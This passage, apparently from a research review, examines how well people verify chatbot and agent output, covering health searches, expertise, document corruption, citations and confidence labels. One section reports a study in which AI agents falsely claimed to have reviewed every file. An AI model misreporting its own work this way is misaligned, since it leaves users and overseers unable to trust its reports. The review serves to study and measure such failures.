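The studies so far mostly asked people to judge an answer using only the page in front of them. Checking other sources should work better, but how well depends on what the user finds and how they use it. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) watched 22 people research four health questions with a web search on one side of the screen and a chatbot on the other. Participants talked through what they were doing, which let the researchers record how they checked. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane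 reviews, which combine the results of clinical studies.

| Question | Right before searching | Right after searching | Confidence before (1–7) | Confidence after (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? (No) | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? (Yes) | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? (Yes) | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
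| Does traction help low back pain? (No) | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

Across 88 sessions, people gave the right answer 56 times before searching and 54 times afterwards, but they became much more confident on every question. They did well when the treatment worked and badly when it didn't. One explanation is that web pages and chatbots provide more information about how a treatment might help than about its failure in trials.

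Mayerhofer and colleagues looked at four ways of checking: judging whether a source seemed trustworthy, comparing sources to pick the better one, looking for agreement between sources, and comparing findings with prior knowledge. Using at least one of these barely correlated with getting the right answer (0.03). The most common check was judging trustworthiness, which often meant glancing at a site's name or an article's date. Agreement between sources is better evidence, but several pages can repeat the same mistake.

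Checking may still be useful despite this result. With 88 sessions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2. People also checked more often when they used both the search engine and the chatbot, which they were more likely to do on the two hard questions. This could hide a benefit of checking. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and gave no sources unless asked. One participant asked it for studies supporting its claim about antioxidants and got the question right.

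In the 17 sessions where people used only the chatbot, they checked its answer just once. One participant who accepted a chatbot's answer explained, "That actually sounds logical."

### What experts catch

An expert can catch many more errors than a layperson in the same few seconds of reading. If a chatbot says that a cold remedy and a painkiller are safe together, a customer may see nothing wrong, while a pharmacist may notice that both contain paracetamol, so taking the full dose of each would mean a double dose. If the customer accepts 60% of wrong answers and the pharmacist accepts 10%, their checks match the weak and strong ones in the earlier example.

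In the quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot's answer was wrong, while people who thought the question would be hard for a chatbot did better. Feeling familiar with a subject is different from knowing facts about it, so self-rated familiarity may be a poor guide to whether someone can rely on their own quick check.

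Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined expertise in a much larger group, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each session and rated the user's apparent expertise at the task on a five-point scale. It also judged whether the session had succeeded and looked for firm signs of success, such as passing tests, saved work or the user saying the result was right.

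Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These figures adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other differences. When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, while the other groups abandoned 5 to 7%.

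The relevant expertise was mostly knowledge of the problem. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow. The accountant can't review the code, but can recognise a wrong balance and notice when the script mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month.

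These results fit the idea that experts catch more errors, but nobody planted mistakes in the sessions or counted how many each user noticed. Experts may succeed more often because they give better instructions. The expertise rating also took into account what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so people who caught mistakes were more likely to be rated as experts. A user's approval counted as firm evidence of success, even though a novice might approve work that an expert would reject. Anthropic couldn't see whether the code worked once people started using it.

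Experts also had more to check, because each of their prompts led Claude to write about 3,200 words on average, compared with 600 for novices. An expert could therefore notice more errors per page than a novice and still miss more in total.

### Errors in long documents

A quick check of a long document covers only a small part of it. Suppose a report has 40 sections and the user reads four at random. If only one section contains an error, they have a 10% chance of reading that section. If ten sections contain errors, they have a 70% chance of reading at least one of them. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing careless work throughout a document than at finding a single serious mistake, which they will usually miss.

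*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, an April 2026 paper from Microsoft Research, reported mostly errors of the second kind. It introduced DELEGATE-52, the simulation of long editing jobs described earlier. The researchers gave a model a real document, such as a charity's accounts, and asked for a change that could be undone, such as splitting the accounts into a separate file for each type of expense. A fresh session of the same model then had to merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage without marking the edits by hand.

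After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the documents from the three best models matched the originals by 72% to 81%, which gives the 25% average loss mentioned earlier. Many round trips changed almost nothing, and about 80% of the total loss came from a few that each lowered the match by 10 points or more.

With GPT 5.4, the first round trip caused serious damage in 14% of runs, but by the tenth, 55% of runs had suffered it at least once. A user who carefully checked only the first result would usually have found no serious damage. Early results were also a poor way to choose between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT 5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%.

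Better models also left damage that is harder to see. The weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice because the document is shorter or a heading is missing. The strongest models mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it. A cook might notice a recipe that calls for 800 g of butter instead of 200 g, but few people would notice one altered payment in a year's accounts without comparing the two versions line by line.

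The models did best on Python code, which is one of the easiest things to check. Of the 19 models tested, 17 preserved the Python files almost perfectly. Even the best model met the researchers' standard of at least a 98% match in only 11 of the 52 domains.

Nobody intervened in these simulations, whereas in real work someone might notice a problem after the third edit and stop it from spreading. The researchers also gave four models tools for running code and handling files, which made the results slightly worse. Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, cautioned that this basic set-up doesn't represent commercial systems built for particular kinds of work. Newer models probably do better, since the score after 20 edits rose from 15% to 72% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. But *DocOps* reported in July 2026 that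 agents editing documents still did substantially worse on tasks with more steps to keep track of.

### An agent's report on its own work

After a long job, an AI agent usually writes a summary of what it did. Reading the summary takes a minute, so users may be tempted to do that instead of inspecting the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured how far users can rely on such summaries (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). They asked agents running on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. The five jobs included checking a billing service for security problems and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's memory for a single task, so every job was feasible.

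The researchers compared each agent's final report with the log of its actions. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%.

The earlier arithmetic shows that these reports are weak evidence of a complete review. Before the user read the report, the chance that the review was complete was 32%. If the report disclosed no gap, the chance rose only to 37%, because most reports from incomplete runs disclosed none either. If the report included an explicit claim that the agent had read everything, the chance was at most 47%, even generously assuming that the report from every complete run included the same claim.

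Smyth and colleagues had planted defects, such as security faults, in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32%. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 2% of the time when they hadn't. A user who checked the log for unopened files would therefore have had a much better warning of missed defects than one who relied on the agent's report.

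These rates come from jobs that the researchers deliberately made demanding, partly because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones. Another AI model classified the reports. The results suggest that a summary is least reliable on long, tedious jobs, which are also the jobs users least want to check by hand. They don't mean that most summaries of everyday tasks are false.

An agent's report is a weak check because the same system produces both the work and the report. If the system has misunderstood the job, it will probably describe the wrong result as a success. Training may make this worse. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders who see only a convincing final answer reward claims of completion as well as actual completion, and that claiming to have read 100 files takes far less effort than reading them. They didn't test this explanation, though it resembles what happened when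 Wen's team trained models on imperfect ratings.

Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77% of the planted defects, more than any other group. Their admissions were still more useful to users than claims of success, because users knew that some files needed checking.

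## Explanations and sources that make checking cheaper

A chatbot can include its reasoning, a quotation or a link, which might make its answer easier to check. If people don't check because it takes too much effort, these additions should help them catch more errors. Several experiments have tested this.

### Five experiments with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of a maze's four exits the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw a highlighted line showing the route to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

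A participant could solve the maze, follow the line or accept the suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected people to weigh the effort of each option against the reward for being right. In a small maze, following the line takes about as much effort as solving it, but in a large one it takes far less. The line should therefore reduce overreliance mainly in large mazes, and more so if it is easy to follow.

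| Experiment | New participants | Comparison | Reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 340 | Highlighted line instead of a suggestion alone, small maze | 0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| 1 | | The same, medium maze | 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1) |
| 1 | | The same, large maze | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.8) |
| 2 | 170 | Highlighted line instead of written directions, medium maze | 1.6 (0.6 to 2.8) |
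| 2 | | The same, large maze | 1.6 (0.7 to 2.6) |
| 3 | 31 | Line that stops at the wall instead of a suggestion alone, large maze | 3.3 (1.3 to 5.4) |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, large maze | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.5) |
| 4 | | Highlighted line instead of a suggestion alone, large maze | 2.5 (1.7 to 3.4) |

These reductions are statistical estimates, not percentages, and their size suggests they are differences in log-odds. If so, the highlighted line in the first experiment cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a large maze to roughly a sixth. It made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In large mazes, people who saw the line also chose the right exit more often overall, so they weren't just rejecting more suggestions.

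In the second experiment, some people saw the same route in words ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. They had to trace each step themselves, and they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people given no explanation.

The third was meant to make mistakes obvious. One line stopped at the wall, and another turned blue after crossing it. The 15 people who saw the blue line never accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the test was small, but it suggests that people rarely accept an answer when they can see that it is wrong.

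In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent, but the highlighted line had a larger effect than the higher pay.

The last experiment measured how much 76 people valued explanations. Participants chose between doing a maze with a suggestion alone for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits, starting at 50. The researchers adjusted the lower reward after each of five choices to estimate how many credits a person would give up for the explanation. In medium mazes, participants valued the highlighted line 17 credits more than they did in small mazes, and 19 credits more than written directions. Nineteen credits were worth about 2 cents, and a correct medium maze paid at most 10 cents.

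### What mazes can show about chatbots

The maze experiments show that people catch more errors when checking takes less effort, at least on a task where anyone can do the check. They show less about delegation, because participants couldn't decline the AI's suggestion. The last experiment comes closest to testing delegation, since people gave up money for help they could check more easily.

Most chatbot answers are harder to check than a route highlighted on a maze. Anyone can follow the route without special knowledge, it contains everything the user needs, and a wrong route always crosses a wall. But if a chatbot wrongly says two medicines are safe together, it might smoothly describe how the body handles each one, and a lay reader couldn't tell which step was false.

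Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried a task more like using a chatbot. People answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, sometimes with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The researchers stopped early because they saw no large effect. They suspected that highlighting saved little effort because people could easily skim five paragraphs, and at least 17 of the 57 people given the longer text without highlighting said they had skimmed, scanned or searched. That explanation fits the theory, but the researchers chose mazes after seeing no large effect with text, so the effect may be much smaller for everyday questions.

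### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves someone's decisions only as far as it lets them verify the answer. It doesn't have to describe how the AI reached that answer. A highlighted route through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit some other way.

They give two examples in which an AI highlights part of a text. In one, it says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted biography. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. In the other, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. To find that out, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the job they had given to the AI.

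Fok and Weld want a person and an AI working together to do better than either would alone. A perfect check makes this possible even with a poor AI. Suppose an AI is right 10% of the time and a person 80%. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and do the rest themselves, getting 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right.

Fok and Weld's table of earlier research covers 29 tasks. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. That was not true in 21 of the other 24. The remaining three had good results, but people did as well without the explanations. This supports the argument, but it isn't an independent test, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. The five successes also include the maze experiments.

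Even a good explanation may let the user confirm an answer but not rule it out. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has none. A similar problem arises when the user wants the best option. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which has the shortest route. A line to one exit isn't enough, because the user has to compare all three. Likewise, a link to a £40 train ticket shows that the ticket exists, but not that it is the cheapest.

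### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept an answer without making the answer easier to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people and a fictional AI called Theta. Participants answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

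| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so people without help accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in wrong answers accepted.

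Even with sources, people's acceptance of an answer was not a good sign that it was right. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and people accept its answers at the rates in the sources row, about 81% of the accepted answers will be right. Ordinary questions are less misleading than these, so sources may help more in everyday use.

Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave people an easy way to catch the mistake. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

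Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared AI explanations with source text. They asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had three paragraphs picked out by a search program, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

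The acceptance rates below follow from the overall accuracy and acceptance that Irons and colleagues report.

| Help with checking | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| A model-written explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% |

People with the explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, the same rate as the weak check in the earlier calculations, but they rarely rejected a right one, so overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (81% to 86%). People with the retrieved paragraphs took 13 seconds less per judgement and still caught most errors, although they rejected more right answers.

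The study's design may exaggerate the harm from explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one. An AI that gave the case for and against might mislead people less. The study also left out articles for which people had barely used the help, so it shows how well people check with each kind of help but gives little evidence of how often they would choose to check.

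The kind of answer mattered too. The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the whole article did better than those with the explanation, and possibly better than those with the three paragraphs. A few paragraphs may not contain everything a summary should cover.

### Following a citation

A link to a source should make a chatbot's claim easier to check, because the user doesn't have to find the source. But this works only if the link opens, the page supports the claim, and the user reads it.

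Links were rare in the saved chats described earlier, but some newer modes supply dozens. In "deep research" mode, a chatbot reads many web pages and writes a long report with citations. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted an average of 113 web addresses per question from Gemini 2.5 Pro's research mode and 41 from OpenAI's.

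Rao and colleagues then tested whether the addresses worked. Across ten models and research agents, 5% to 18% failed to open. Between 3% and 13% of all addresses both failed to open and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. In a second test, 17.4% of the addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave on healthcare and medicine failed, compared with 4.0% on mathematics.

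Broken links are easy to fix because a program can find them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of links in their final answers confirmed as broken fell from between 5% and 16% to less than 1%. Some pages blocked the tool, so it couldn't check every link.

Cited pages that don't support the claim are a more common problem than broken links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy PwC, tested research agents running on 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 94% to 100% of links opened and 81% to 96% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim only 39% of the time for the worst model, GPT-5 Mini, and 77% for the best, Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier audit of search engines and research agents, *DeepTRACE* (2025), found citation accuracy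 of 40% to 80%.

An unsupported claim may still be true, and Onweller and colleagues' method may make citations look worse than they are. An AI judge compared each claim with the cited page and failed it if the support was uncertain. If several sentences came before a citation, the method also assumed the citation was meant to support all of them. Newer models may do better.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. A long report with many working links can therefore look well researched and still be hard to check.

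Unsupported citations also waste the user's time. Suppose reading a cited page takes one minute and looking up a claim independently takes three. For a report with 40 claims, a user who ignores the citations spends 120 minutes. A user who reads each cited page first, then looks up only the claims it doesn't support, spends about 68 minutes if 77% of the citations support their claims, 100 minutes if 50% do, and 140 minutes if 17% do. In the last case, ignoring the citations is faster.

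In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source, and 45 clicked one every time they had the chance. When people clicked, they took about a minute longer and answered correctly 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they didn't. On questions that Theta got wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they clicked and 24.2% when they didn't. Those who clicked therefore still accepted most of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. People chose whether to click, so careful participants may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

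Opening other pages may not help. In the quiz experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search didn't. This is also only a correlation. One possible reason is that an AI answers the exact question, while search users must find the relevant sentence themselves.

A citation can discourage checking. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 Germans answers about the 2024 European elections and asked which they would verify. Neither a reminder to verify nor a list of sources made people significantly more likely to say they would, and highly credible sources made them less likely. The survey didn't record whether people actually clicked on sources, but it makes sense that a familiar newspaper's name would reassure them. Checking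 less may be reasonable if the newspaper supports the claim, though the figures on citation accuracy suggest that it often won't.

### A button for checking

A chatbot could offer to check its answer instead of providing sources to read. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* in 2026 with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. The assistant gave each of them false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. Some people had no way to verify it, and some saw only a small warning icon. Others had a button that would show whether evidence backed the answer. Some of this group had to click the button to continue, and the rest could choose whether to click it.

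People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to Penn State's report on the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, as nearly half of those who had the choice did.

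That rate is high compared with Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people clicked a source for about a quarter of the answers that had one. Clicking a single button takes less effort than reading three web pages, which may explain the difference, but the experiments differed in many other ways. People who chose to click may also have been more doubtful from the start.

Every answer in the Penn State study was false, so anything that lowered trust looked like an improvement. The study can't show whether clicking the button would also make people trust correct answers less or would restore their confidence in them. The button also shifts checking from the user to a fact-checking service, so it is only as reliable as that service.

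### Designs that lower the cost of a real check

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June 2026 review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, distinguishes features that make an answer easier to verify from features that make it feel complete. It puts sources in the first group and suggests that explanations often belong in the second. It also found only weak and mixed evidence that general warnings about errors change what people do.

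The distinction is useful, but the same feature can have either effect. The highlighted line through a maze was an explanation that helped people catch errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources made people more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong, and most people never opened a source. The effect depends on whether users can find mistakes with the feature and whether they use it that way.

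Few studies measure checking directly. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding in verifying it, and relying on it. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification. If people accept fewer wrong answers, they may be checking better, or they may have become more suspicious of all answers. To find out which, researchers need to include right answers too and record what people look at.

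The best-supported design for factual answers is to quote the exact source passage next to each claim. The user can then see at once whether the passage supports the claim, without opening the source and searching it. A chatbot's paraphrase doesn't allow this, because the paraphrase itself may be wrong. The chatbot should also link to the full source, since a quotation can mislead out of context and a summary can leave things out.

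For calculations and plans, a chatbot can make its answer easier to check by listing steps that the user can test separately. If it splits a restaurant bill, for example, it could list what each person ordered and each person's total. This helps only if reading the list takes less effort than splitting the bill by hand. Four pages of reasoning about a small sum would take more effort to check than doing the sum.

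Programs can do some of the checking before the user does. They can already remove broken links, and could flag a quotation that doesn't appear on the cited page or two figures that contradict each other, so the user wouldn't have to look for these problems. Citing fewer pages might also help, though nobody seems to have tested whether users then read more of them.

These designs could make some medicine questions much easier to check. Suppose a chatbot says a daily tablet and a painkiller interact. It could quote the warning in the painkiller's leaflet against a class of drugs, and the line in the tablet's leaflet showing that it belongs to that class. Someone with no training could compare the two in under a minute. If the chatbot says the medicines are safe together, no single line can confirm it, so the user would have to read every warning in both leaflets and recognise the ones that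 apply, or ask a pharmacist.

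## Whether a chatbot should say that an answer is hard to check

When a chatbot says that two medicines are safe together, the reader has to either check with a pharmacist or trust the answer. The reader may not realise that they are making this choice, so the chatbot could point it out.

### Confidence and checkability

A confidence signal gives the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "85% confident". A checkability signal would instead show how hard it would be for the user to find out whether the answer is wrong, and how to try. For the medicines, it might read, "If this were wrong, you probably couldn't tell by reading it. A pharmacist can check it in a few minutes if you list everything you take." In their study of chat records, Biswas and Lin similarly separate expressions of uncertainty from prompts that suggest a way to check.

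An answer can be doubtful but easy to check, or almost certainly right but impossible for the user to judge. The confidence levels in this table are only illustrations.

| Request | Chatbot's confidence | Could the user tell if the answer were wrong? | Useful note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a half-remembered film | Low | Yes, on sight | None |
| Cut one's own email to 100 words | High | Yes, by reading it | None |
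| Say whether two common medicines are safe together | High | No | How to ask a pharmacist |
| Explain how a street got its name | Low | Not without an archive | A few words of doubt |

A confidence signal would put a warning on the film title, where the user doesn't need one, and might leave the answer about the medicines unmarked.

Knowing the AI's error rate doesn't help users much if they overestimate how many errors their own check catches. In the earlier 30-minute task, suppose the user knows that the AI is wrong 20% of the time and that a missed error wastes 300 minutes. They read each answer for two minutes and believe this catches 90% of errors, so they expect to spend an average of 15.4 minutes per task. If reading catches only 40%, the average is 42.4 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand. Repeating the 20% error rate wouldn't change that, but if a note led them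 to use a ten-minute check that does catch 90% of errors, the average would fall to 23.4 minutes.

### How a chatbot would produce the signal

The chatbot would first estimate the chance that its answer is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three common ways to do this: using the probabilities the model gave to the words it chose, asking the model to state its confidence as a number, and asking the same question several times to see whether the answers agree. All three can fail. A model may give a word a low probability only because a synonym would have worked as well, its stated confidence is often too high, and it can make the same mistake every time.

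The chatbot then has to infer which checks this user can make. Someone who writes "can I take these together?" is probably not a pharmacist, but a pharmacist might type the same thing. Earlier chats could help, though people also ask questions for their relatives, and many wouldn't want a chatbot to keep a profile of what they don't know.

The chatbot could ask users what they can check, but they may not know. In a small study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify a solution to a simple problem and 59.1% felt able to verify a solution to a complex one. The experiments on quick checks suggest that people often overestimate this ability.

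Neither the chatbot nor the user can notice some gaps in an answer. For example, a chatbot that has never come across a rare interaction can't tell the user to look for it. *VArify* (2026) describes a tool that helps food scientists verify a language model's answers by showing the evidence it retrieved. A scientist can look into anything unfamiliar in that evidence and ask why something familiar is missing. But the tool gives no cue about a relevant fact that it didn't retrieve and the scientist doesn't know.

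The chatbot also has to judge the stakes, which depend on what the user will do with the answer, and most people don't mention that. For example, getting the origin of a street name right matters more than usual if the council is about to engrave it on a plaque.

Even if the chatbot gets all of this right, it can word the message badly. "Please verify important information" leaves out what to verify and how. A more specific note could reassure people and make them less likely to check. In the German survey described earlier, highly credible sources made people less likely to say they would verify an answer, and "you can confirm this in the leaflet" might have the same effect on someone who never opens the leaflet.

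A rough calculation shows how much the value of a note that an answer is hard to check depends on the time a missed error would waste. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and users notice none of the errors. The note takes five seconds to read and leads one user in five to make a ten-minute check that catches 90% of errors. Reading and checking then take about 2.1 minutes per answer on average, and 0.9% of answers have an error that gets caught. If a missed error wastes 300 minutes and a caught one means 30 minutes of redoing the work, catching errors saves about 2.4 minutes per answer, slightly more than the note takes. If a missed error wastes 1,200 minutes, the net saving is about 8 minutes per answer. If it wastes only 60 minutes, the note takes more time than it saves, so a chatbot that attached it to every answer would waste a lot of people's time.

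### Interviews and an experiment on confidence labels

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of a chatbot saying how hard an answer is to check. The closest evidence comes from studies of confidence signals, a few of which included advice about checking.

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chat about a medicine's side effects, with confidence labels, percentages or panels of sources. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

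One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". This person would see no reason to ring the pharmacy if the chatbot gave a high confidence rating on the medicines. Another participant used confidence to decide "how much research I should put in myself", and suggested that the chatbot bold the parts users should fact-check, which is close to a checkability signal.

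Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults in June 2025. Each person looked for at least 30 seconds at a screenshot of one exchange about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. In half of the versions, the answer was wrong. It recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high.

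The answers came with one of six treatments:

- no indicator
- a small label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

People rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. This 0.15-point difference is small, but it is as large as the difference between their ratings of right and wrong answers, so the label influenced people about as much as whatever they could work out from the answer itself. The label didn't significantly change how people rated the information they had for evaluating the answer, which averaged 3.39 with low confidence and 3.43 with high.

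The type of indicator also mattered little. Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted a chatbot with a confidence label slightly more than one with a percentage, by 0.13 standard deviations. Afterwards, they trusted a chatbot that had been right 1.9 standard deviations more than one that had been wrong, so it is unsurprising that the type of indicator had no significant effect by then. The earlier ratings are the relevant ones for checking, because a user deciding whether to ring a pharmacist doesn't yet know if the answer is right.

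Trust fell more after the reveal among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable for information-seeking, because people judge a confident mistake harshly. They also suggest that the indicators worked less well for medical answers, but they found no significant difference between topics in the effect of high or low confidence.

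The low-confidence sentence about the snake plant came closest in the experiment to telling readers how hard an answer is to check. It said that few sources gave the same instructions and told readers to double-check with a gardening resource. The sentence about acceleration also told readers to double-check but didn't say how, although dividing 4 by 2 would have been enough. Every version of the medical answer ended by telling readers to consult a health professional, so the experiment can't show what effect that advice has.

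Combining sources with a confidence sentence scored highest for giving people enough information to judge the answer, at 3.50 against 3.34 for the bubble. This is mildly encouraging, but the treatment changed the sources, the level of confidence and the advice to check all at once. Participants also had no task that used the answer and couldn't check it from the screenshot, so the study measured their impressions, not their behaviour.

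### Uncertainty in words

How certain an answer sounds can strongly affect whether people rely on it when they have little other information. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 88% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm sure it's", 52% if it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and none if it began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". The effects are smaller with real answers, which contain much more than an opening phrase.

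In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 US adults eight hard yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time, and could also use any other sources. Half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one group, and with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems" for another. The table shows estimates of how often people's final answers matched the AI's. The last row shows how often people who never saw the AI's answers gave the same ones.

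| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with no uncertainty | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| "I'm not sure" on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| "It's not clear" on half the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |

Saying "I'm not sure" raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal wording had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and people accept its answers at the rates in the first two rows, about 84% of accepted answers will be right without "I'm not sure" and 87% with it.

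The phrases appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped by making people warier of the whole system, which is useful when half the answers are wrong. Making people wary at random would help much less if the chatbot were wrong 5% of the time. Phrases that appeared mostly on wrong answers might work better in both cases.

People also reported doing their own internet search more often when an answer included "I'm not sure" (34% of the time) than when the same group saw an unmarked answer (23%). But Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in overall use of sources, so the phrase may only have changed which questions people looked up.

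A much smaller study found a larger effect. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz questions in a laboratory. The participants opened the cited source for 70% of the answers that began with an expression of uncertainty and 30% of the others. This is very weak evidence, because there were only six participants and their only way to check an answer was a "View Source" button. In the ordinary chats described earlier, people checked hedged answers only slightly more often than other answers.

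### Highlighted words and scored steps

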